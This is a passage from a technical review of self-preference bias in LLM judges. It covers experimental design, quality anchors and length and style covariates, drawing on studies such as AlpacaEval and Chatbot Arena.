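Unlike a label swap, rewording can change quality. If the synonyms made an answer worse, judges would choose it less often even if they were just as biased. Mahbub and Feng therefore showed the same reworded answers to judges that had not written them, and those judges' preferences changed much less. This comparison identifies the part of self-preference that depends on wording, but only if the synonyms reduce quality equally for every judge. Human raters also found no difference in 2,500 blind judgments, although a sample of that size could miss a preference of a couple of percentage points.

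Using only cases where the judge's own answer is wrong also makes the test too favorable, because any change that leads the judge to choose its own answer less often will raise its accuracy. Across all questions with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, which dropped 2.8 points. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from a general shift away from the reworded answer.

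Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, although they had expected it to fall further. With style equalized, judges still preferred the answer they agreed with. Rewording can't remove this part of self-preference. Comparisons alone also can't distinguish it from an honest judgment of quality, so Mahbub and Feng could call it harmful only because they knew the correct answers.

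A label swap therefore gives a clean estimate of the effect of stated authorship, but most evaluations don't state the author. Rewording gives a less clean estimate of an effect that is present in most evaluations. Rewording is more useful for studying self-preference in ordinary evaluations, while label swaps are needed to study a system whose prompts or filenames reveal the author.

### Planning the comparisons

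Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps before collecting verdicts.

1. Show every pair to every judge in both orders.
2. Use a crossed design with at least four families, and two candidates from each if possible. The two candidates show how sharply a judge distinguishes texts by the same family, which reveals its sensitivity apart from its family preference.
3. Add judges from at least two families with no candidate in the study. Repeat the analysis without each of them in turn, since a large change in the results suggests that the omitted judge has a lean of its own.
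4. Check the rank of the planned regression table.
5. Set aside some texts for a label experiment, with each text under the judge's name, a rival's name and no name. Analyze these verdicts separately, because labels change how judges treat the text.

With four families, eight candidates and six judges, the first three steps require 336 verdicts per prompt, or 67,200 for 200 prompts. Popov's 25,920 scores cost $48. At a similar price per text read, the full design would cost roughly $250, so cost is rarely a good reason to use only one judge.

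The analyst can run the rank check before collecting any verdicts. They write one row for each planned combination of judge and ordered pair, assume plausible values for the scores and sensitivities, and calculate how much the log-odds in that row would change with each parameter. The design identifies the parameters if the rank of this table equals the number of parameters. Trying several sets of values is worthwhile because a design can fail to identify the parameters at special values, such as when candidates have equal quality.

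This table applies the check to a model with a separate sensitivity for each judge and a family coefficient for each judge that has relatives among the candidates. It leaves out position effects, which the swapped orders identify. With n candidates, each judge supplies n − 1 independent log-odds.

| Design | Independent log-odds | Unknowns | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two families, two candidates each, one judge per family | 6 | 6 | 5 |
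| The same with one outside judge | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Three families, one candidate each, one judge per family | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Four families, one candidate each, one judge per family | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Four families, two candidates each, one judge per family and two outside judges | 42 | 16 | 16 |

The first design cannot separate the effects even though it has as many log-odds as unknowns. The third would work if all judges were equally sensitive, an assumption Popov's estimates for own-family text rely on. The last has 26 more log-odds than unknowns, and the analyst can use the extra ones to test whether the model fits.

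As Liu and colleagues point out, a ridge penalty guarantees a finite estimate but doesn't make an unidentified model identifiable. The rank check should therefore leave the penalty out. A design can pass this check and still give estimates too imprecise to be useful, for example if only a few comparisons involve an outside judge. Once the analyst decides how many verdicts to collect for each row, the same table gives the expected standard errors. The analyst can then check, before collecting any verdicts, whether a family preference of a given size would be detectable.

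## Bringing in outside evidence of quality

Comparisons alone can't reveal a bias that every judge shares, or separate a single judge's self-preference from the quality of its own text. A quality anchor, meaning evidence of quality from outside the judges under study, can do both. Examples include human votes and answers that a program can check.

If qᵢ is the anchor's value for response i, it replaces the unknown quality score. The log-odds that judge k picks its own response i, shown first, over another model's response j are then

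γₖ(qᵢ − qⱼ) + βₖ + λₖ

Since the q values are known, we can identify a judge's sensitivity γₖ, position effect βₖ and self-preference λₖ from that single judge's verdicts. But λₖ now measures support beyond what the anchor predicts, so errors in the anchor can bias it.

### Human ratings in a regression

Spiliopoulou and colleagues anchored quality with human ratings. Their regression predicts the rating that judge k gives to response i:

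rating = aₖ + γₖhᵢ + λₖ·own + φ·sibling + c + error

Here hᵢ is the average human rating and aₖ is the judge's leniency. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response, and "sibling" is 1 if another model in its family did. Both are otherwise 0. The constant c differs between the six qualities rated, such as helpfulness and completeness. Because each judge has its own aₖ and γₖ, general leniency doesn't count as self-preference.

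Three trained people rated each of 5,364 responses. The estimated preferences were small, but so were the differences between models, since most of the judges' average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the estimated self-preference.

The raters' agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha tends to be low when almost all ratings are high, and that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. That agreement shows that the raters were careful, but not that their ratings are a good anchor. Raters who gave every response full marks would agree perfectly, but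 their ratings couldn't be used to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones, which an anchor has to do.

### What a noisy anchor leaves behind

Suppose a fair judge always rates a response at its true quality. Responses from the judge's own model are one point better on average than those from other models. A human rater scores half of the responses one point too high and the other half one point too low. Each row below stands for two responses, one that the human scored too high and one that the human scored too low.

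| Author | True quality | Human scores | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| Other models | 6 | 5 and 7 | 6 |
| Judge's own model | 5 | 4 and 6 | 5 |
| Judge's own model | 7 | 6 and 8 | 7 |

A regression on these eight responses gives

judge's rating = 2.5 + 0.5 × human score + 0.5 × own

The estimated self-preference is 0.5, although the judge has none. The rater's errors weaken the link between human scores and the judge's ratings, so the slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The regression therefore corrects for only half of the model's one-point advantage, and the other half is included in the bias estimate.

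In general, the amount left over is

γ × (1 − r) × (average quality of own responses − average quality of others)

where r is the reliability of the human scores, meaning the share of their variance within each group of authors that reflects real quality. Here r is 0.5. Collecting more responses would not change the result, but adding raters would. With four raters whose errors are independent, r rises to 0.8 and the false self-preference falls to 0.2. If the judge's model were worse than the others, the error would have the opposite sign and could hide a real self-preference.

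If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study has a reliability of about 0.54. Nearly half of a model's real advantage could then remain in its estimated self-preference. This could help explain why the estimates were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative for Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest models. It probably does not help explain the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main results held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in a model family left out of the comparison.

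All nine models judged the same responses, so an analyst could also add a constant for each model that wrote responses. These constants would absorb most of the quality that the human ratings miss and any bias that the judges share, so λₖ would no longer include that shared bias. The constants would show where the judges as a group differ from human raters, although they would still include some unmeasured quality.

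### What human votes measure

A human vote records which of two responses one person preferred. This is the right evidence if the evaluator wants to know what users like. But if the question has a correct answer that the voter can't check, the vote mostly measures how convincing each response looks.

Votes also combine the preferences of people who disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' human check, two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. A single score per candidate treats such disagreement as noise, even if one group of users consistently prefers short answers and another prefers long ones.

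People may also favor a position or a style. The human part of Cai and colleagues' model has no position term, so a human preference for the first slot could distort the scores if the orders were unbalanced. Also, if a judge likes long responses more than people do, and its own model writes long responses, a regression on human ratings will count this as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by adding length to their model, and the estimates barely changed, but other differences in taste could have the same effect.

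### Calibrating many judges to a few human votes

Human votes are expensive, so evaluators usually have few of them and many verdicts from language models. Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, uses both. It estimates each judge's scores for the candidates with position effects removed, then finds the consensus of these scores and, optionally, the main patterns of disagreement around it. The simplest version assumes that the human scores are a multiple of the consensus:

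human score of candidate i = c × consensus score of candidate i

The human votes then only have to determine c. Without the judges, they would have to determine N − 1 differences among N candidates.

Cai and colleagues prove when this helps. They measure error as the expected log loss in predicting human votes, minus the lowest loss possible. With n human votes, the error is approximately

(N − 1)/(2n) for human votes alone

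Δ + d/(2n) for the calibrated consensus

where d is the number of quantities calibrated, here 1, and Δ is the error that would remain even with unlimited human votes because people and judges differ. Calibration is better as long as n is below (N − 1 − d)/(2Δ). With 20 candidates and a Δ of 0.01, it is better up to about 900 votes. With six candidates, human votes alone become better after about 200.

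A second version of DIAL fits the human votes and the judges' verdicts together, so the human votes can also change the consensus. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well the model would predict a human vote left out of the fit at each setting.

The experiments agree with this account. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 candidates and 21 judges, the calibrated rankings were close to the held-out human ranking even with few human votes. The model based on human votes alone needed 800 of them to give finite scores in every random split. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, adding human votes barely improved the simple version but kept improving the adaptive one. The details of DIAL seem to matter less than combining the two kinds of evidence, because a simpler calibration method matched the adaptive version to within 0.013 in Kendall's tau. This measures agreement between rankings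 and equals 1 when they are identical.

DIAL has no source term. In the simplest version, a positive c stretches or shrinks the consensus but can't reorder the candidates. If most of the judges overrate one family, that family keeps its place in the ranking however many human votes the evaluator collects. The adaptive version can correct this only if it has enough human votes to outweigh the judges. An analyst who suspects family preference should therefore include source terms when estimating the judges' scores, before calibrating them.

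### Gold judgments from other models

Some researchers use language models from outside the study in place of people. Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold" judgment. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. Their measure, the DBG score, is

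share of prompts on which the judge picks its own response − share on which the gold judges pick it

The DBG score comes from a Bradley–Terry model in which the judge's log-odds are the true quality difference plus a bias. It subtracts the rate at which gold judges pick a model's responses from the rate at which the model picks its own, which can change which model appears more biased. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own responses over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked its own 50.0% of the time. But the gold judges picked Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, compared with +4.5 for Llama.

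On 100 prompts with three pairs of models each, human annotators agreed with the gold judgments 74% of the time, and the human and gold win rates differed by at most 3 points. In a separate check, the gold judges agreed with one another more often, 81% to 87% of the time. This may be because they share preferences that people don't have, or because the human verdicts are noisier.

Errors in the gold judgments have a similar effect to errors in human ratings. If a model truly writes the better response 80% of the time, and the gold judges get 20% of pairs wrong at random, the gold judges will pick its responses only 68% of the time. If the model itself judged every pair correctly, it would appear to favor its own responses by 12 percentage points.

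The DBG score has a larger problem with weak judges, because its formula assumes that every judge is as sensitive to quality as the gold judges. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B picked its own responses over those of Llama-3.1-70B 49.5% of the time, while the gold judges picked them 27.9% of the time. The difference, 21.6 points, is its DBG score. A judge that chose at random would have scored about the same, so the score need not indicate strong self-preference.

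### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks avoid errors of taste in the anchor. Wei-Lin Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. They used pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and defined two measures:

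legitimate share = choices of its own correct answer / all choices of its own answer

harmful rate = choices of its own wrong answer / all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97.3%. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

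The legitimate share is weak evidence about bias, because a judge that always chose itself would score 95% if its own answer was the correct one in 95% of the pairs. The harmful rate is more informative, but it depends heavily on the opponent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 100% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B. A judge without self-preference might also choose its own wrong answers if it rates answers by their general quality, because a small model's answer may look worse even when it is correct. The average also gives all seven opponents equal weight, although a strong judge has very few wrong answers that a weak opponent got right.

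The published tables also contradict each other. For Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, they give 100% for both the legitimate share and the harmful rate. By definition, a legitimate share of 100% means that the judge never chose its own wrong answer over a correct one, while a harmful rate of 100% means that it always did. The researchers may have handled ties differently for the two measures, which is a reason not to trust small differences in the harmful rate.

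### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and would then also choose a wrong answer by someone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior response with one from another model that had also failed on the same prompt. The opposing response stayed the same. Their measure is the average of

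P(judge picks its own inferior response) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior response)

They applied this check to four earlier experiments, including those of both Chen groups and of Mahbub and Feng. Across 37,448 comparisons, they report that 51% of the initial findings stayed statistically significant. The main table lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 of them significant. They estimate that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured.

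The check shows that the earlier measures counted a lot of ordinary error as bias, but the 89.6% figure makes the remaining bias seem smaller than it is. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. Roytburg and colleagues' method attributes 69% of the model's self-preference to the baseline, but the remaining 19.3 points correspond to a shift of roughly 0.8 in log-odds.

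The 51% also depends on sample size. A 9.4-point difference for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, measured on 29 problems, was not significant, while a 1.0-point difference for Llama-3.1-8B on a programming benchmark was. The test also detects only positive effects. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries a probability of 49.2% and other models' inferior summaries 67.0%, and the test classifies this result as no self-preference.

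Two responses that both lose to a third can still differ in quality, so this baseline doesn't fully remove quality differences either. Roytburg and colleagues reached similar conclusions, with less precise estimates, when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. For those problems, agreement with the final answer can't explain the remaining preference.

The baseline also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have the judge write out its reasoning first. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 from 56.9% to 19.3%. But using the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen judges often showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it. Reasoning may therefore help judges recognize wrong answers in general without making them fairer toward other models.

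### Pairs of nearly equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality by selecting pairs in which it hardly differs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses by 20 other models to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. Self-preference is

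share of pairs in which the judge picks its own response in both orders − baseline

The baseline is the share of pairs between two other models in which the judge picks a designated response in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference estimate, picking its own response in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 19.3% compared with 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three showed no clear effect.

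The scores are too noisy to guarantee equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response. If their errors are independent, the difference between two averaged scores has a typical error of about half a point, twice the tolerance. So when a strong and a weak model receive the same score on a prompt, the strong model's response is probably still better. A narrower tolerance doesn't solve this, because the errors are in the scores.

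The baseline can't remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In a pair between two other models, either response can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. It measures the judge's consistency, whatever style the judge prefers. If a judge likes long responses and its own model writes them, the measure counts this as self-preference even if every other judge likes them just as much.

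The baseline does show which estimates are uninformative. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.7%, which means the judge changed its choice in about 99% of pairs when the order was swapped, so we can't infer from its estimated self-preference of zero whether it judges fairly.

### Do stronger judges favor themselves more?

The five studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models show more self-preference, but they measure different things.

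| Study | Quality anchor | Measure of self-preference | Result for stronger judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human ratings | Higher ratings for own text at the same human rating | Mixed |
| Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues | Majority of three outside models | Own win rate minus gold win rate | Less |
| Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues | Correct answers | Choosing own wrong answer over a correct one | More |
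| Roytburg and colleagues | Correct answers or outside models | Extra support for own inferior response over another model's | More within the Qwen2.5 family |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores from two outside models | Extra choices of own response in near-equal pairs | No clear link |

The sharpest conflict concerns the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues report a DBG score of 41.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion, and conclude that larger models are less biased. Roytburg and colleagues analyzed the responses and gold judgments released with that study and found the opposite. This table shows the average probability that each judge gave to inferior responses.

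| Judge | Own inferior response | Another model's inferior response | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, regardless of the responses' source. Because its own responses were usually worse, choosing them about half the time gave it a high DBG score. The larger judges chose inferior responses less often, but they improved less when the inferior response was their own. The DBG score therefore fell because the larger judges were better at judging, not because they had less self-preference.

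Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' result has the opposite problem. A strong model that gets a question wrong may be confident in its mistake and reject the correct answer regardless of who wrote it, and their harmful rate includes this effect. Comparing the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers removes much of it, but on MMLU the difference still rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B.

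Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer wrong answers of their own to favor. Multiplying each difference on MMLU by the number of questions the judge got wrong gives the number of extra votes for its own wrong answers. This is about 5 for Qwen2.5-3B and 9 to 11 for each of the four larger models. From 7 billion parameters upward, the stronger preference and the smaller number of mistakes roughly cancel out.

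This pattern may not hold beyond one family. Yang and colleagues compared models from many developers, which differ in training and writing style as well as size, and found no clear link between quality and self-preference. The link was also weak among the newer models in Ansari and colleagues' medical study. An evaluator should therefore choose a strong judge for its accuracy but still measure its self-preference directly.

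## Choosing covariates for length, style and familiarity

Candidates' responses differ in length, amount of formatting and how familiar their wording is to a given judge. An analyst can measure these properties and include them in the model as covariates. Adding them can help explain why a judge favors some responses, but it can also remove real quality differences from the scores, or part of the source effect the analyst set out to measure.

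### What a covariate adds to the model

A covariate adds c(xᵢ − xⱼ) to the log-odds of picking response i over response j, where xᵢ is a property of response i, such as its length. A property that both responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, drops out because only the difference matters. If c is 0.25 per standard deviation of length, a response that is one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, ignoring any position effect.

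The covariate should capture what the judge responds to. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. A word count doesn't distinguish elaboration from filler, so its coefficient would average two opposite reactions.

### Length that varies from prompt to prompt

Comparisons can't identify the coefficient of a property that is fixed for each candidate. But the length of a candidate's responses varies from prompt to prompt, so we can estimate the coefficient for length.

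Suppose model A's responses are 300 words longer than model B's on half the prompts and 100 words longer on the other half. After removing position effects, the judge's log-odds for A are 0.5 on the first half and 0.3 on the second. The regression attributes the difference to length, at 0.1 per 100 words. Extending the fitted line to equal length gives A an advantage of 0.2, compared with 0.4 at the actual average gap of 200 words. The 0.2 is an extrapolation, because A never wrote a response as short as B's.

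The estimate also assumes that A's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones. If half of the slope reflects better answers, perhaps because A wrote more where it explained its reasoning, the judge's bias is only 0.05 per 100 words and A's advantage without that bias is 0.3. The correction would then have removed 0.1 of real quality. The length coefficient can also be too small, for example if a model rambles when it can't answer the question. More comparisons wouldn't correct either error.

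### Confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose an evaluator tends to show the longer response first, and the judge favors long responses. Length then affects both the position and the verdict, so a model without a length term would attribute part of the length effect to position. Liu and colleagues simulated judges with position, length and family effects, and made the display order depend on length. With 10,000 judgments, the typical error in the estimated win probabilities was 11.6 percentage points without any of these terms, 5.3 with length alone and 2.4 with all three.

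A mediator lies between the cause and the outcome. Length is a mediator here because the model that writes a response determines its length, which in turn influences the verdict. Controlling for length removes this part of authorship's effect and leaves the direct effect, which is the difference that would remain at equal length. Unlike controlling for a confounder, which corrects an estimate, controlling for a mediator changes which effect is being estimated.

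*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, calls length and formatting confounders, but adds that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. "Mediator" is more accurate here, because a response's length can't influence which model wrote it. The regression is the same under either name, but "confounder" suggests that the uncontrolled score is a mistake, when it correctly describes which responses people prefer as written.

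### Which covariates to include

Family preference can also work through style. Suppose a judge's own family uses more lists than other families, by one standard deviation on average. Each standard deviation of list use raises the log-odds that this judge prefers a response by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the other judges. Lists then give the judge's family an advantage 0.3 larger in log-odds with this judge than with the others, and other factors add perhaps another 0.1.

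In a crossed design, adding one list coefficient shared by all judges leaves the estimated family preference at about 0.4, because a shared coefficient can't describe a difference between judges. Giving each judge its own list coefficient reduces the estimate to about 0.1. Liu and colleagues' model has a separate length coefficient for each judge, so its family coefficients exclude any preference that works through length.

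Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. An evaluator who wants to know whether this judge will distort a leaderboard needs the 0.4, because the candidates will keep using lists. A researcher who wants to know whether the judge responds to anything besides lists needs the 0.1.

| Question | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which model's responses do people prefer as written? | Position | Length, style |
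| Which would they prefer at equal length and formatting? | Position, length, formatting | – |
| How much does a judge favor its own family, for any reason? | Position, family | Judge-specific style terms, familiarity |
| How much of this would remain if the families wrote alike? | Position, family, judge-specific style terms | – |

Position belongs in every row because the evaluator sets it and it says nothing about the response.

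Predictive accuracy is a poor basis for choosing covariates. Adding length to a version of Liu and colleagues' model that had only quality and judge sensitivity lowered the log loss on new prompts by 0.001 to 0.006, depending on the dataset. Despite this small gain, length could still be important for a candidate with unusually long responses. Even a large gain wouldn't show that length is a bias, because a covariate that tracks real quality also improves predictions.

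### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in 2023 and 2024, compared a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The win rate was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard responses, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

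Their correction models the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

θₘ − θ_b + φₘ · tanh(length difference / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)dₓ

Here s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so length can shift the log-odds by at most φₘ. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline, with dₓ as the difficulty and the ψs as each model's response to it. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages over the instructions:

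100 × average of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)dₓ)

The researchers first estimated the difficulties using data from all models together, then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately. So adding a new model didn't change the existing scores.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The remaining range isn't necessarily bias, since the most concise answer possible may really be worse. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise reports that the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model trained to follow length limits still varied between 23% and 29% with the length requested.

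The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a suggestive improvement (p = 0.07). This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than people did. Because Arena's voters also favored longer responses, the higher correlation does not show that the corrected ranking measures quality alone.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of responses won 3.7% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. The attack works because the regression estimates each model's length coefficient, φₘ, from that model's own responses. In this extreme case of length correlating with real quality, the short responses were terrible and the long ones good, so the regression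 attributed the losses to length. Adding a penalty on φₘ reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

The researchers suggest adding other biases to the regression in the same way, including a judge's preference for its own outputs, but a single judge's verdicts can't identify that preference. In their comparison of three judges, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 45.5% when it judged itself, compared with 32.7% under GPT-4 and 28.2% under Claude. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate was also higher under Mistral Large, at 28.9%, compared with 19.3% and 16.7%. For both models, the log-odds of winning were about 0.6 higher under Mistral Large than the average under the other two judges, so Mistral Large's low sensitivity to quality differences could explain most of its apparent self-preference.

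### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows people two anonymous responses and asks which is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe its style control. The log-odds that the left response wins are

θ_left − θ_right + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

The four covariates are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each property x,

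z = (x_left − x_right) / (x_left + x_right)

which is then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 before rescaling, and responses of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula treats these two differences as equal. Liu and colleagues use the logarithm of the length ratio, which is close to Arena's version unless one response is several times longer than the other.

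Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, so changing a single model's responses has little effect on it. In the first published fit, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long responses tend to contain more lists. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other covariates are included in the fit.

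The rankings depend on this choice too:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS acknowledged that this analysis is observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute that improvement to style.

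Later extensions make the line between style and quality harder to draw. Arena has also tested controls for emoji and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time has no bearing on how well a response is written, but it is part of a product's quality. Style effects can also differ between tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

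Arena had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added two more covariates, one for each preference, for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

The organization term resembles a family preference, except that the model shares an organization with the model that wrote the earlier turns rather than with the judge. Arena can estimate it because the same model sometimes shares that organization and sometimes doesn't. But people who chat with one company's model may do so because they like how that company's models write, and the coefficient would then include their real preferences. Removing this effect makes sense for a ranking meant to describe users in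 general, but it would hide useful information from a company that wants to know what its own users like.

### How predictable the text is to the judge

Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly by giving each judge the first 400 characters of each response and recording the probability it assigned to each token, given the text before it. The average log-probability was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other responses, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50% and 25% per token.

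Adding the difference in predictability between the two responses to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61% reduction. For two equally good responses, this lowers the own-family response's estimated chance of winning from 57% to 53%. An advantage of one standard deviation in predictability added 0.144 to a response's log-odds of winning.

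Awuni and colleagues call this result descriptive, not causal. One reason is that adding any useful predictor to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients, but this usually makes them larger, so it is unlikely to explain the drop. Their more serious reasons are that a common cause, such as similar training data, could make a text both easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be preferred, and that familiarity may correlate with qualities that justify the preference.

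If familiarity causes the preference, it is a mediator, and the judge still favors its own family by 0.299 in practice. The remaining 0.116 therefore isn't the "true" family preference. It may also be partly due to familiarity, because 400 characters give only a rough measure of how familiar a whole response is.

A better test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment comes close, but it tested whether judges recognized their own text and did not measure predictability. For now, text likelihood is a promising explanation of family preference, but evaluators should leave it out of the covariates when estimating the size of that preference.

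### When correcting for length does harm

A length correction can do harm if longer responses really are better, as it did on SummEval. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* used simulations to find the correlation between quality and verbosity at which the correction begins to do more harm than good. It measured success by how many of the best items the corrected ranking recovered. The simulations varied one feature at a time from a standard setup with 30 items and a bias of 1 in log-odds.

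| Feature changed | Values | Correlation above which correction does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the judge's bias | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 |
| Number of items | 15, 30, 60 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Spread of true quality | 0.6, 1.2, 2.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.42 |
| Penalty on the length coefficient | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.51 |

The crossing point varies too much to use a single value as a rule for new data. When the judge is strongly biased, the correction can remove some real quality and still help, because it also removes a lot of bias. It cannot help when the judge is unbiased, and in that case it lowered the share of the best items recovered from 86% to 79%.

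In tests with real judges, correcting for length has both hurt and helped. On Nectar, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each, the reference ranking also favors detail, and correcting for length lowered recovery of the two best answers from 58% to 52%. On one part of LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting there raised agreement with the right verdicts from 58% to 86%. But that correction was fitted using right verdicts, so the result doesn't show that comparisons alone would have been enough.

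An evaluator can't calculate the correlation between quality and length from the judge's verdicts, but can check whether a correction helps. The researchers propose collecting a few trusted verdicts and applying the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. In 6,000 trials for each number of trusted verdicts, this rule wrongly applied the correction twice with 5 verdicts and never with 10 or more. The rule was also conservative, applying the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was unrelated to quality, even with 40 trusted verdicts. Those 40 verdicts cost about $0.14 when a stronger model supplied them, but a stronger model may share the judge's bias toward long answers, so human verdicts are safer.

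## Random effects and dependent judgments

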